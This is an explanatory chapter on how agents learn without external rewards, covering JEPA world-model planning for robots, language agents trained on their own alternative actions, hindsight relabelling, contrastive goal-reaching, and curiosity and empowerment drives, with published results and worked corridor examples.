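Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. Oddly, picking up and placing a box, which includes a grasp, worked more often than grasping alone. The gap to Octo on the cup tasks is too large to be luck, but the differences between tasks deserve little weight.

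The other baseline was Cosmos, a world model that generates video. It used the same kind of search in one of the labs, with 80 samples in each of ten rounds, and needed 4 minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds, even with 800 samples per round. A full pick-and-place run takes 18 actions, so planning one would take about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of the reaching trials but never completed a pick-and-place.

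The people running the trials did some of the planning themselves. For pick-and-place, they supplied three photographs showing the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. The predictor gets no information about the camera's position, so it must infer from the image which way "forward" is, even though the robot's base is often out of view.

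### Larger models and a single photograph

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate photographs and asked how much a larger predictor helps. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot data with recorded actions, from 12 types of robot, on top of a frozen encoder. The prediction error $L$ followed a regular curve in the amount of computation $C$ spent on training:

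$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

$E$ is the error that remains however much computation one adds, and the other constants set how quickly the rest shrinks as computation increases. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which are around 0.2, to within about 0.001. For real-robot recordings, $E$ is 0.218. Going from $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations lowers the error on these recordings from roughly 0.29 to 0.23, and another factor of ten lowers it by only about 0.01. More computation on the same data would therefore help little, and Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to depend mostly on more varied recordings.

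In simulation, simpler abilities emerged with less training. Moving the arm to a position took about $10^{20}$ training operations, moving while holding an object took about three times as many, and reaching around an obstacle took about $10^{21}$. No model trained with fewer than about $10^{22}$ operations could push an object toward a target, even though any movement in the right direction counted as a success.

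The largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts on a real arm. The model with 4 billion parameters reached 60%, 30% and 21%. Both pick-and-place rates are well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% and 80%, though the trials used different set-ups. The most obvious reason is that a single photograph of the final state doesn't show that the gripper must first go to the object. Two policies from other groups, which were trained by imitation and take written instructions, did better on pick-and-place (40% and 53%) but succeeded in at most 22% of grasps and 12% of lifts. Zholus and colleagues suggest that words such as "lift" are rare in those policies' training data.

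### Drift over long predictions

A planner that looks many steps ahead uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. A corridor model that mispredicts one move in twenty predicts every move of a four-move plan correctly 81% of the time, but all 99 moves along a 100-cell corridor only 0.6% of the time. The number of possible plans also doubles with each move. Re-planning after every action helps with both problems, as long as a short plan is enough to identify a good first move.

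A robot arm often can't move straight toward its goal. To reach a point behind a kitchen appliance, for example, it must first move sideways or away from that point. On a simulated version of this task, Zholus and colleagues found that smaller models often beat larger ones. They had trained the predictor to build on its own output for only two steps, but the task needed accurate predictions much further ahead. When they extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training, the prediction error fell and larger models did better again. They also switched to sharper images in that phase, so the longer predictions may not explain all of the improvement.

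*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) instead shortens the chain of predictions by stacking several world models. Each model has its own features and takes steps twice as long as those of the model below. The top model plans toward the goal in a few large steps. The first state in its plan becomes the goal for the model below, and so on down to the lowest model, which outputs movements. The program thus generates the kind of intermediate goals that people had to photograph for V-JEPA 2-AC.

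In a maze that a simulated four-legged robot must cross, a single model reached the goal in 18% of trials. A stack of three models reached it in 73% and used less computation for planning. Adding a fourth model lowered success to 63%. The three-model stack did badly at pushing a T-shaped block. It needs long clips to learn from, and the recorded episodes for that task are short, so it had only 58% as many recorded steps to learn from as the single model. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of real robots and compared the gripper's planned path with the path the human operator had taken, but they have not yet used it to control a physical robot.

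### Distances that do not measure progress

Planning also fails if the distance between features is a poor measure of how far away the goal is. Suppose the corridor robot's features show only whether two cells are the same, so the distance is 0 at the goal and 1 everywhere else. No three-move plan from cell 1 reaches the goal at cell 5, so all eight possible plans end at distance 1. As with sparse reward, the planner has no basis for choosing among them, even though every prediction is correct.

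The maze robot comes close to this. The lowest model's features describe the position of every leg, and their distance from the goal's features is nearly constant except near the goal. The higher models leave out the legs' positions, which change too fast to predict over long steps, and keep the robot's position in the maze. Distance in their features therefore rises more smoothly as the robot gets farther from the goal along the corridors. To separate the benefit of better distances from that of intermediate goals, Zhang and colleagues let the lowest model plan alone but measured distance in the higher models' features. With the three-level stack, this succeeded at most 22% of the time, against 73% for the full method. Stacked planning with the same features at every level had only a little over half the full method's success rate. The robot apparently needs both the better distances and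 the intermediate goals.

The distance to the final goal does not fall steadily, even along a successful demonstrator's path. Zhang and colleagues scored how steadily the distance falls, with 1 meaning a constant decrease. The distance to the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75 across four environments, while the distance to the next intermediate goal scored at least 0.89.

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) documents a more complete failure. It studies LeWorldModel, the small world model that Zhang and colleagues used as their single-level baseline. LeWorldModel learns its encoder and predictor together from images, with an extra loss term that spreads the features out to prevent collapse. The model succeeds in 98% of trials at pushing a large T-shaped block. On a similar task with several small objects and a small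 pusher, it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials.

The spreading term kept the features of different images distinct, but those features contained almost no information about the pusher or the objects. Estimates of the pusher's position from the features were off by 163 pixels on average, compared with about 165 for always guessing the middle position. Random actions changed only 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% in the task with the large block, so an encoder that ignored everything movable lost very little accuracy. The planner then computed nearly the same cost for every plan. Larger objects did not help, because the pusher still rarely moved them. When Strohm and colleagues made the objects lighter and the pusher larger and faster, so that actions changed more of the image, success rose to 53%.

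Adding a small extra network, an inverse dynamics model, also repaired the model without changing the scene. This network had to infer the action from two successive sets of features, which forced the encoder to keep whatever the action affected. Average success rose from 0.3% to 35%. The improvement vanished when the recorded actions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the features.

Scores varied widely around the average, from 99% for moving the pusher to a coloured zone to zero on the hardest pushing tasks. On the medium pushing tasks, the repaired model scored 24%, barely better than the 20% from always moving in a single well-chosen direction. The best evidence for purposeful pushing comes from the next difficulty level, where the model scored 16% and moving in a fixed direction never worked.

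Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, go further and train the features to match physical measurements. Besides recovering the action, an extra network must work out the true physical state, such as positions and speeds, from two successive sets of features. Only training uses the measurements, and the planner then works from images alone. The table gives the success rates on four simulated tasks.

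| Task | LeWorldModel | Inverse dynamics | Inverse dynamics and measured state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 86% | 63% | 85% |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 96% | 83% | 98% |
| OGBench-Cube (moving a cube) | 74% | 85% | 87% |

Adding the measurements beat inverse dynamics alone on every task. The comparison with LeWorldModel is weaker because Liu and colleagues took its figures from the paper that introduced it, and because with 50 test problems, the two-point lead on PushT is a single problem. On the cube task, an older model with a frozen, pretrained encoder scores 86%. The method also needs the full physical state for every training image, which a simulator provides automatically but internet video lacks.

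### Who supplies the goal

In all these systems, a person chooses the goal. A photograph is an awkward way to specify it, because someone usually has to bring about the result before photographing it. Zholus and colleagues recorded the goal image for the RoboJEPA trials by moving the arm through a set motion and placing the object by hand. A photograph also specifies too much. If the goal is to have a cup on the shelf, the arm's position in the picture is irrelevant, but it still affects the planning objective.

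Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to turn the current image and a sentence such as "push the red object to the green zone" into the features of a goal, without changing the world model. The pusher reached the right zone in 84% of trials with sentences, compared with 100% with goal images. When they swapped the positions of the two zones, the pusher still went to the zone named in the sentence.

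With a single sentence as the goal, pushing succeeded in only 4% of the medium and hard trials. Three sentences in sequence, for getting behind the object, pushing it halfway and finishing the push, raised this to 25%. Replacing a single image of the end with images of the same three stages raised success from 27% to 62% on the medium tasks and from 16% to 55% on the hard ones. The world model and the search were the same throughout, so many of the failures came from a lack of intermediate goals rather than a limit of the model. A person defined these stages, but H-JEPA shows that a program can sometimes find them, though it too starts from a final goal that somebody else has chosen.

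### Language agents that learn from their own detours

Prediction can also improve a policy without search. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that use websites and software tools. It supplements expert demonstrations with the results of actions the expert did not take.

The researchers return to each state $s_i$ in the demonstrations and have the untrained agent propose several actions $a_i^j$ that differ from the expert's. They carry out each action and record the resulting state $s_i^j$, which might be a new page, the output of a tool or an error message. The agent receives no score for these actions, which can outnumber the expert's by up to ten to one.

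One way to use them is implicit world modelling. The language model learns to predict the text of the state that followed each action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_{\theta}(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

If the agent entered an impossible date on a flight-booking site, for instance, the network learns to predict the page with the error message. The same network then trains on the expert's actions by ordinary behaviour cloning. The finished agent outputs an action directly, without predicting and comparing pages as a planner would. The prediction training helps only through the parameters that both tasks share.

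The other way is self-reflection. The language model receives the expert's action, one of the alternatives and the results of both, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's choice was better. Suppose that a customer wants a shirt for at most $20, the expert clicked on a blue one for $15, and the agent tried a red one for $30. The explanation might point out that the red shirt exceeds the budget. The agent then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action $a_i$, from the original state alone:

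$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_{\theta}(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$$

This second loss contains the expert's preference, because the model must always explain why the expert was right, even if the alternative would have worked just as well. With many alternatives, some also lead to success, which may be why self-reflection did best with only two to four alternatives per state, while implicit world modelling kept improving with more. In implicit world modelling, the predictions are neutral, and the preference enters when the agent copies the expert afterwards.

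The researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. Both methods beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. The results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, are typical. Its scores are success rates, except on SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
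|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tools in several domains) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions that need a search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
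| WebArena-Lite (general websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Self-reflection helped most where a plan must satisfy several constraints, as in TravelPlanner. Implicit world modelling did well where the environment responds predictably, as in WebShop. There, it beat imitation trained on all the demonstrations while using only one eighth of them. On general websites, both methods still failed more than 90% of the time.

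The improvement seems to come from observing the results of alternative actions. When the researchers had the model explain the expert's actions without seeing what any alternative led to, success in WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. A model trained directly to prefer the expert's actions over the alternatives, also without seeing the resulting pages, reached 53.1% before training broke down. This was better than imitation but worse than either new method.

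To try several actions from the same state, the agent must be able to return to that state each time, a practical limitation that the success rates do not reflect. Returning is easy in a simulated shop but may be impossible on a live site after an action such as buying a ticket.

A program can check the results in WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA, so the researchers could continue training there with reinforcement learning. They gave every version of the agent the same rewards, settings and number of training steps. The agents that had learned from their detours did better afterward than those that had only imitated. Their lead grew in ALFWorld and shrank but remained in the other two. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations, did worst on all three tasks, and their training was unstable.

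## Learning to reach goals from the agent's own attempts

Suppose the corridor robot sets out for the charger in cell 5. It moves right, left, right, right, and ends up in cell 3. The run failed to reach the charger, but it is a correct example of how to get from cell 1 to cell 3. If the robot's policy takes a goal as an extra input, it can be trained on this run with "cell 3" as the goal. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. It lets the agent use its own attempts as demonstrations, and the finished policy outputs actions directly, without searching through plans.

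The idea of relabelling an attempt with a substitute goal dates from 1993 and became popular through *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The paper compares it to a hockey player who misses the net on the right and learns which shot would have scored if the net had stood further right. The method still uses a reward. For each substitute goal, the program recalculates the reward as if the agent had been aiming there, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the result. In one test, the agent had to match a target pattern of bits by flipping one bit at a time. Relabelling increased the longest row that a neural-network version of Q-learning could solve from 13 bits to 50, a length with about a million billion possible patterns.

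### Imitating relabelled attempts

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, do without the reward. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), repeats four steps:

1. Draw a goal from a given set.
2. Run the current policy toward that goal.
3. Treat each action in the run as a correct way to reach every state that came later in the run.
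4. Train the policy on all runs so far by behaviour cloning.

A run of $T$ moves through states $s_0, \dots, s_T$ yields the examples

$$\mathcal{D}_{\tau} = \{(s_t,\, a_t,\, g = s_{t+h},\, h) : t \ge 0,\; h > 0,\; t+h \le T\}$$

where $g$ is the substitute goal and $h$ the number of moves the agent took to get there. The robot's four moves give ten examples. Four of them have cell 3 as the goal:

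| Cell | Move | Moves left to reach cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 4 |
| 2 | left | 3 |
| 1 | right | 2 |
| 2 | right | 1 |

Going left from cell 2 is a poor way to reach cell 3, but the robot arrived there three moves later, so the move counts as correct. A policy trained on these rows and told to get from cell 2 to cell 3 in three moves will go left, right, right. It arrives on the last move, and the new run adds the same three examples to the data. Training doesn't discourage the detour, because Ghosh and colleagues define success as being at the goal when the run ends. Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.9$ would value the direct move at 1 and the detour at 0.81.

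The policy can also work without the number of moves left as an input. In cell 2, it then has one left move and one right move to copy, so it goes right half the time and takes an average of three moves to cover a distance of one.

More wandering makes such detours rarer in the data. If the robot moves at random from cell 2 and the program relabels up to four moves ahead, 80% of the examples for cell 3 go right, and a policy that always takes the most common action goes straight there. Ghosh and colleagues found fairly direct routes in their experiments, and suggest this is because a single network has to serve for every number of remaining moves. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) relabels an expert's demonstrations in the same way, on the assumption that the expert took the fastest route between any two states along the path. This assumption is plausible for an expert but not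 for a wandering robot.

Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks against two reinforcement learning methods that received rewards, PPO and TD3-HER, the second of which also used relabelling. GCSL ended much closer to the goal when pushing an object and when manipulating one with a robotic claw, and slightly closer in the game Lunar Lander. PPO was slightly better at opening a door. GCSL learned much more slowly when a fixed policy collected all the data, so it helps to keep collecting attempts with the updated policy. Its main weakness is exploration, since it finds new places only through the randomness of its own policy.

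### When chance affects the outcome

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that copies the relabelled data closely enough is nearly optimal if each action always has the same result in a given state and the data cover all the options. Relabelling is less reliable when the results of actions depend partly on chance.

Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in ten and carry it the wrong way. It is in cell 4, and its goal is the charger in half of its runs and cell 3 in the other half. It always chooses the correct direction, so it reaches the charger on the next move in 90% of the runs where that is its goal. But one in ten of the moves that end at the charger is a slip that happened when the robot chose left. Relabelling marks these left moves as correct for reaching the charger. When the goal is the charger, the retrained policy therefore chooses left one time in ten, and its success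 rate falls from 90% to 82%.

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) explains such losses by dividing the method into two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour over all the goals it was pursuing. The second shifts this average toward the actions that led to a given goal. In cell 4, the average behaviour reaches the charger half the time, and the second step raises this to 82%, which doesn't fully make up for the loss from averaging. In the paper's own example, the policy loses 13% of its reward. A larger network or more data can't prevent the loss, and repeating the procedure can make the policy worse each time. The risk is greatest when different goals require different actions in the same states. Always taking the most probable action would fix the policy in cell 4. The paper also describes a modified method that is guaranteed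 to improve the policy under some assumptions.

### Learning which futures follow an action

Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates how likely each action is to lead to the goal and picks the action with the highest estimate. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use two networks in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a possible later state into a list $\psi(s_f)$ of the same length. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives a similarity score, $f(s,a,s_f) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f)$.

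Training uses two types of pairs. A genuine pair joins a recorded state and action with a state $s_f^{+}$ from later in the same run. A false pair joins them with a state $s_f^{-}$ that followed some randomly chosen state and action. The networks learn to tell the two apart by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,s_f^{+})\big) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(f(s,a,s_f^{-}))\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a score into a probability that the pair is genuine. The loss contains no reward.

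The score ends up measuring the chance of reaching a goal because of how often each type of pair occurs. Suppose that after going right from cell 2, the robot is in cell 3 at 40% of the later moments that training samples, and that cell 3 makes up 20% of the states in false pairs. Among pairs that join "cell 2, right" with cell 3, genuine ones are then twice as common as false ones. The best possible classifier gives such a pair a probability of 2/3 of being genuine, which means $e^{f} = 2$. In general, the best score $f^{*}$ satisfies

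$$e^{f^{*}(s,a,g)} = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the chance of finding the agent at $g$ at a later moment, and $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is overall. If going left from cell 2 leads to cell 3 at only 10% of later moments, its $e^{f}$ is 0.5. The divisor of 20% is the same for both moves, so the move with the higher score is also the one more likely to lead to cell 3. A policy network then learns to choose the highest-scoring action for each goal.

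During training, the method samples near moments more often than distant ones, and the probability of sampling a moment shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ with every step. An action that leads to the goal sooner therefore gets a higher score, so this method, unlike GCSL, favours short routes. However, the estimate describes the agent's average behaviour across all the goals it was pursuing when it collected the data. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues had to discard some training examples to prove that the method converges.

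They call the method reinforcement learning although nobody supplies a reward, partly because the agent must learn by trial and error to maximize a long-run quantity. The other reason is a mathematical equivalence. The paper defines a reward equal to $1-\gamma$ times the chance of reaching the goal on the next step, and proves that the expected return from this reward is exactly $p(g \mid s,a)$. The networks therefore learn the kind of value that Q-learning keeps in its table, divided by $p(g)$. The program never calculates this reward, which is used only in the analysis. Ghosh and colleagues also call GCSL reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from scratch without an expert.

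### A single difficult goal

Agents that practise reaching goals usually start with easy ones. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent only the final, difficult goal and had it pursue that goal in every attempt, using otherwise ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning. They tested it on three simulated robot-arm tasks and a maze. Random actions never succeeded at any of the four, even in hundreds of thousands of attempts.

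| Task | Random attempts, all failures | Average number of attempts to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Follow a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

Long before the first success, the agents learned to move the arm, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. Agents that started from different random numbers developed different techniques. In the block task, one flicked the block over the wall of the bin, and another lifted it across and dropped it gently.

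Aiming only for the hard goal worked better on all four tasks than practising on easy, medium and hard goals that people had chosen. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach also compared it with four other methods. Three were versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One received a reward only near the goal, one combined that reward with hindsight relabelling, and one received a detailed reward for partial progress. The fourth method, RIS, generated its own intermediate goals. These methods rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the maze. The agents with the detailed reward increased their reward during training but still rarely reached the goal. The comparison covers a single reinforcement learning algorithm, so it is weak evidence that rewards in general do harm.

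Nobody has a good explanation for the result. Before the first success, the networks have never seen the goal follow any action, so their scores for it should be meaningless. In Schwarz (2025), *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore*, a Princeton news article, Liu says the approach is unusual "because it seems like a stupid idea". The experiments rule out the explanation that the policy specialises in the one goal. During training, the policy also learns to reach other states from its past runs, and it did worse without this training. Exploration became ineffective when a single network that takes the state, action and goal together replaced the two networks. The similarity between the two lists of numbers therefore seems to drive exploration, but it's unclear how. When the researchers chose an unreachable place in a maze as the goal, the agent headed toward it, got stuck, and left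 much of the maze unexplored.

### Very deep networks

Reinforcement learning usually uses networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with far deeper networks on ten simulated tasks. They scored each agent by the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
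|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Robot arm picks from a bin (hard) | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid goes to a target | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The humanoid's score in the big maze rose about a thousandfold, but only because it started near zero. With 64 layers, it still spends only 6% of its time near the goal. The improvement on the plain humanoid task is more meaningful. With four layers, the humanoid falls over or throws itself at the target, and with 16 it walks there upright. In the U-shaped maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the policy network was kept at 512 layers because training became unstable beyond that. At 256 layers, the humanoid learned to vault over the maze wall.

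The deep agents outperformed five other goal-reaching methods, including GCSL, on eight of the ten tasks. The other two were humanoid mazes, where SAC learned faster at first. SAC did not benefit from having more than four layers. Added depth also lengthened training, from 3 hours with four layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the U-shaped maze.

Deeper networks do better partly because they estimate distance more accurately. In one maze, the robot must first move away from its goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer network gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even those behind the wall, while the 64-layer network's scores followed the path through the maze. The planners in the previous section had trouble with the same kind of misleading distance.

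The deep networks also collected better data. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues let one agent act while a deep and a shallow network both learned from its records. The deep learner did much better when a deep agent had collected the data, but both learners did poorly when a shallow agent had collected it. In tests that used only fixed recordings, raising the depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered performance in two of three environments. The benefits of depth therefore depend heavily on the agent gathering its own data.

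### Inferring the goal from one demonstration

Contrastive agents usually train on goals that people have chosen. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) let the agent choose its own. During practice, the agent receives no rewards or demonstrations, and the program picks the least-visited state in the agent's records as the next goal. Afterwards, a person gives one demonstration, another network infers the demonstrator's goal, and the agent follows its policy toward that goal without further training.

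The inference network trains on the agent's own runs, for which the program already knows the goal. It can't simply choose the state the demonstrator visited most, because some states are easier to reach than others. Every run from cell 1 to the charger passes through cells 2, 3 and 4, so a visit to cell 2 says little about where the robot is heading. Wantlin and colleagues express this as

$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z_g\Big)$$

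where $\tau$ is the demonstration and $r_g$ is the theoretical reward for reaching goal $g$. The term $Z_g$ measures how much of that reward runs collect in general, so it lowers the probability of goals that almost any run would reach. They prove that a well-known rival, forward-backward representations, leaves this term out and can therefore imitate the wrong behaviour.

The new method came closer than this rival to the expert's performance on simulated tasks with a jointed arm, a pushing robot and a four-legged robot. The experts had themselves learned by contrastive reinforcement learning, with access to the test goals, which may have made them easier for a similar method to imitate. A harder test used four-legged robots that had learned to run forward, jump or flip from ordinary rewards. The method beat its rivals here too, once the researchers had extended the possible goals to include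 the speed and rotation of the robot's body. The method is limited because some tasks can't be summed up by a single state, and because the agent needs a simulator to practise in.

### Asking for a high return

Hindsight relabelling also works with scores as labels. Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer label each recorded action with the return, the total reward that followed it. They train a network to predict the action from the state and the return, and at test time a person asks for a high return. Training minimises a supervised loss, as in behaviour cloning, rather than maximising reward. The labels are computed from recorded rewards, though, so these methods still need a reward signal.

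They have a well-known weakness when returns depend on luck. For example, a machine might have two buttons. The left one always pays 6, and the right one pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, an average of 1. In the recorded data, people pressed each button equally often. Every record with a return of 10 shows the right button, so a network asked for 10 always presses right and earns an average of 1. More data doesn't help, because the network has correctly learned which button comes before a return of 10. Asking for 6 would work, but only someone who already knows the odds would know to ask for it. Q-learning with averaged estimates would choose the left button, because it compares the buttons' average payouts.

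Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating only the successful attempts, if done exactly, never lowers the success rate. The two-button example is consistent with this, since pressing both buttons equally often gets 10 in 5% of cases and the trained network does so in 10%. But the average payout falls from 3.5 to 1, because "a return of 10" was a poor definition of success. Russo similarly warns that counting every run above a chosen return as a success can speed up improvement but also lead away from the real objective.

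The theorem is also consistent with the slipping robot, whose success rate fell from 90% to 82%, because it compares the new policy with the behaviour that produced all the data, which reached the charger only 50% of the time. Russo shows that the relative improvement equals the size of the policy change, measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence $\sum_a (\pi'(a)-\pi(a))^2/\pi(a)$, where $\pi$ is the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. For the robot, both are 0.64. So if the choice of action has almost no effect on success, imitating the successes barely changes the policy, and a developer can tell from the small change that the method isn't working.

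## Internal drives such as curiosity and the avoidance of surprise

An agent can also practise without a goal, guided by a number it calculates from its own experience. The number might measure how badly the agent predicted its last observation, how much it can influence what happens next, or, for a language model, how confident it is in its answer. Most of these methods use the number as a reward, but nobody has to judge how well the agent did a task.

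### Curiosity and the noisy screen

A common form of curiosity rewards the agent for wrong predictions. The agent trains a world model alongside its policy, and the reward for each move is the model's error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{\phi}(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ stands for the features of the state the agent reached, and $\hat{\phi}(s_t,a_t)$ for the model's prediction of them.

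Suppose each of the eight possible moves in the corridor earns a reward of 1 the first time, because the robot can't yet predict the result, and 0 after that. A robot that always heads for the nearest untried move reaches the charger in 11 moves, even if it tries left before right in every cell. In a corridor of 100 cells it needs 296 moves, while random wandering takes 9,900 on average. Curiosity therefore works well when reward is sparse. But the move into the charger earns the same reward as the first bump against the left wall. Once the robot has tried all eight moves, every reward is zero and it has no reason to go back to the charger.

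Suppose a screen in cell 1 shows a new random digit after every move. The robot's guess is wrong nine times in ten, however long it practises. When everything else in the corridor has become familiar, the robot can still earn an average of 0.9 per move by pushing against the left wall and watching the screen. Burda and colleagues tested a version of this in 2018. They put a screen in a simulated maze and let curious agents change the channel. The agents became much slower to reach the goal.

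One remedy is to exclude from the features anything the agent can't affect. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) does this with an inverse dynamics model, the same kind of extra network that Strohm and colleagues used to keep the pusher's position in their features. Random digits don't help predict which action the robot took, so the features can omit them. The problem returns if the agent can change the screen's channel, because the picture then depends on the agent's actions.

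A better remedy in principle is to reward learning instead of prediction error. Information gain measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the rules of its environment. After the robot has seen enough digits, its model gives each possible digit a probability of one tenth, and further digits barely change the model. The robot still can't predict the next digit, but it now gets almost no reward for observing it. But calculating information gain requires tracking how uncertain the model is about its own estimates, which is hard with large neural networks.

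### Empowerment

Empowerment is the amount of information an agent's actions carry about later states. For the next $n$ moves from state $s$ it is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(a_{1:n};\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t = s)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one learns about the final state from knowing the actions. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. When every action has a certain result, as in the corridor, empowerment is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different cells the robot can end up in.

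| Starting cell | Possible cells after three moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 bits |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 1.58 bits |
| 5 | 5 | 0 bits |

A robot that prefers states with high empowerment will stay in cells 1 to 3. It avoids the charger because the run ends there, after which its actions have no effect. If charging didn't end the run, and an empty battery could leave the robot stranded, the same drive would send it to the charger regularly.

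Random digits don't add to empowerment, since the robot has no influence over them. But a screen on which it could pick any of ten channels would give it 3.3 bits of empowerment, more than any position in the corridor.

### Curiosity in video games

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) compared internal drives with what people want from a game. The experiments used three Atari games and a tree-chopping task in Minecraft, where the player explores a three-dimensional world. Some agents received the game's score as a reward, some only a curiosity reward, and some both. The curiosity rewards came from ICM and from random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. RND's prediction errors are large for unfamiliar images and shrink as the images are repeated. The table gives the average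 game score per time step.

| Agent's reward | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| ICM | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0 | not tested |
| RND | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.0013 |
| Game score | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Game score and ICM | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 | not tested |
| Game score and RND | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 | 0.0011 |

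In Breakout, the agents driven only by curiosity scored higher than the agent trained on the score alone, probably because the player must keep a ball in play to knock out bricks, and every missing brick creates a new picture. In Seaquest, curiosity alone did about as well as random moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with rare rewards, RND alone earned about 5% of what it earned when combined with the score, and ICM alone earned nothing. None of the agents learned much in Minecraft, where training was short because the simulator is slow. Curiosity was more useful when added to the score, and some combination of the two did best in every Atari game.

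Matusch and colleagues recount that Burda and colleagues tested ICM without the game's reward in 54 environments and found that it often scored well. Matusch's group notes that judging curiosity by game score works for games such as Mario, where the player moves along a single path, but may fail where many tasks are possible. An agent that seeks new scenery in Mario must make progress in the game, whereas an agent in a kitchen could find new things to see by emptying every drawer onto the floor.

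The main part of the study was a correlation analysis. For each of 26 combinations of agent and game, Matusch and colleagues calculated how varied the agent's images were (input entropy), how much it could have learned about the game's rules (information gain), and how strongly its actions affected the next image (a form of empowerment). They shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness to count how often each image occurred. They then compared these measures with the score and with recordings of human players.

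| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Game score | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

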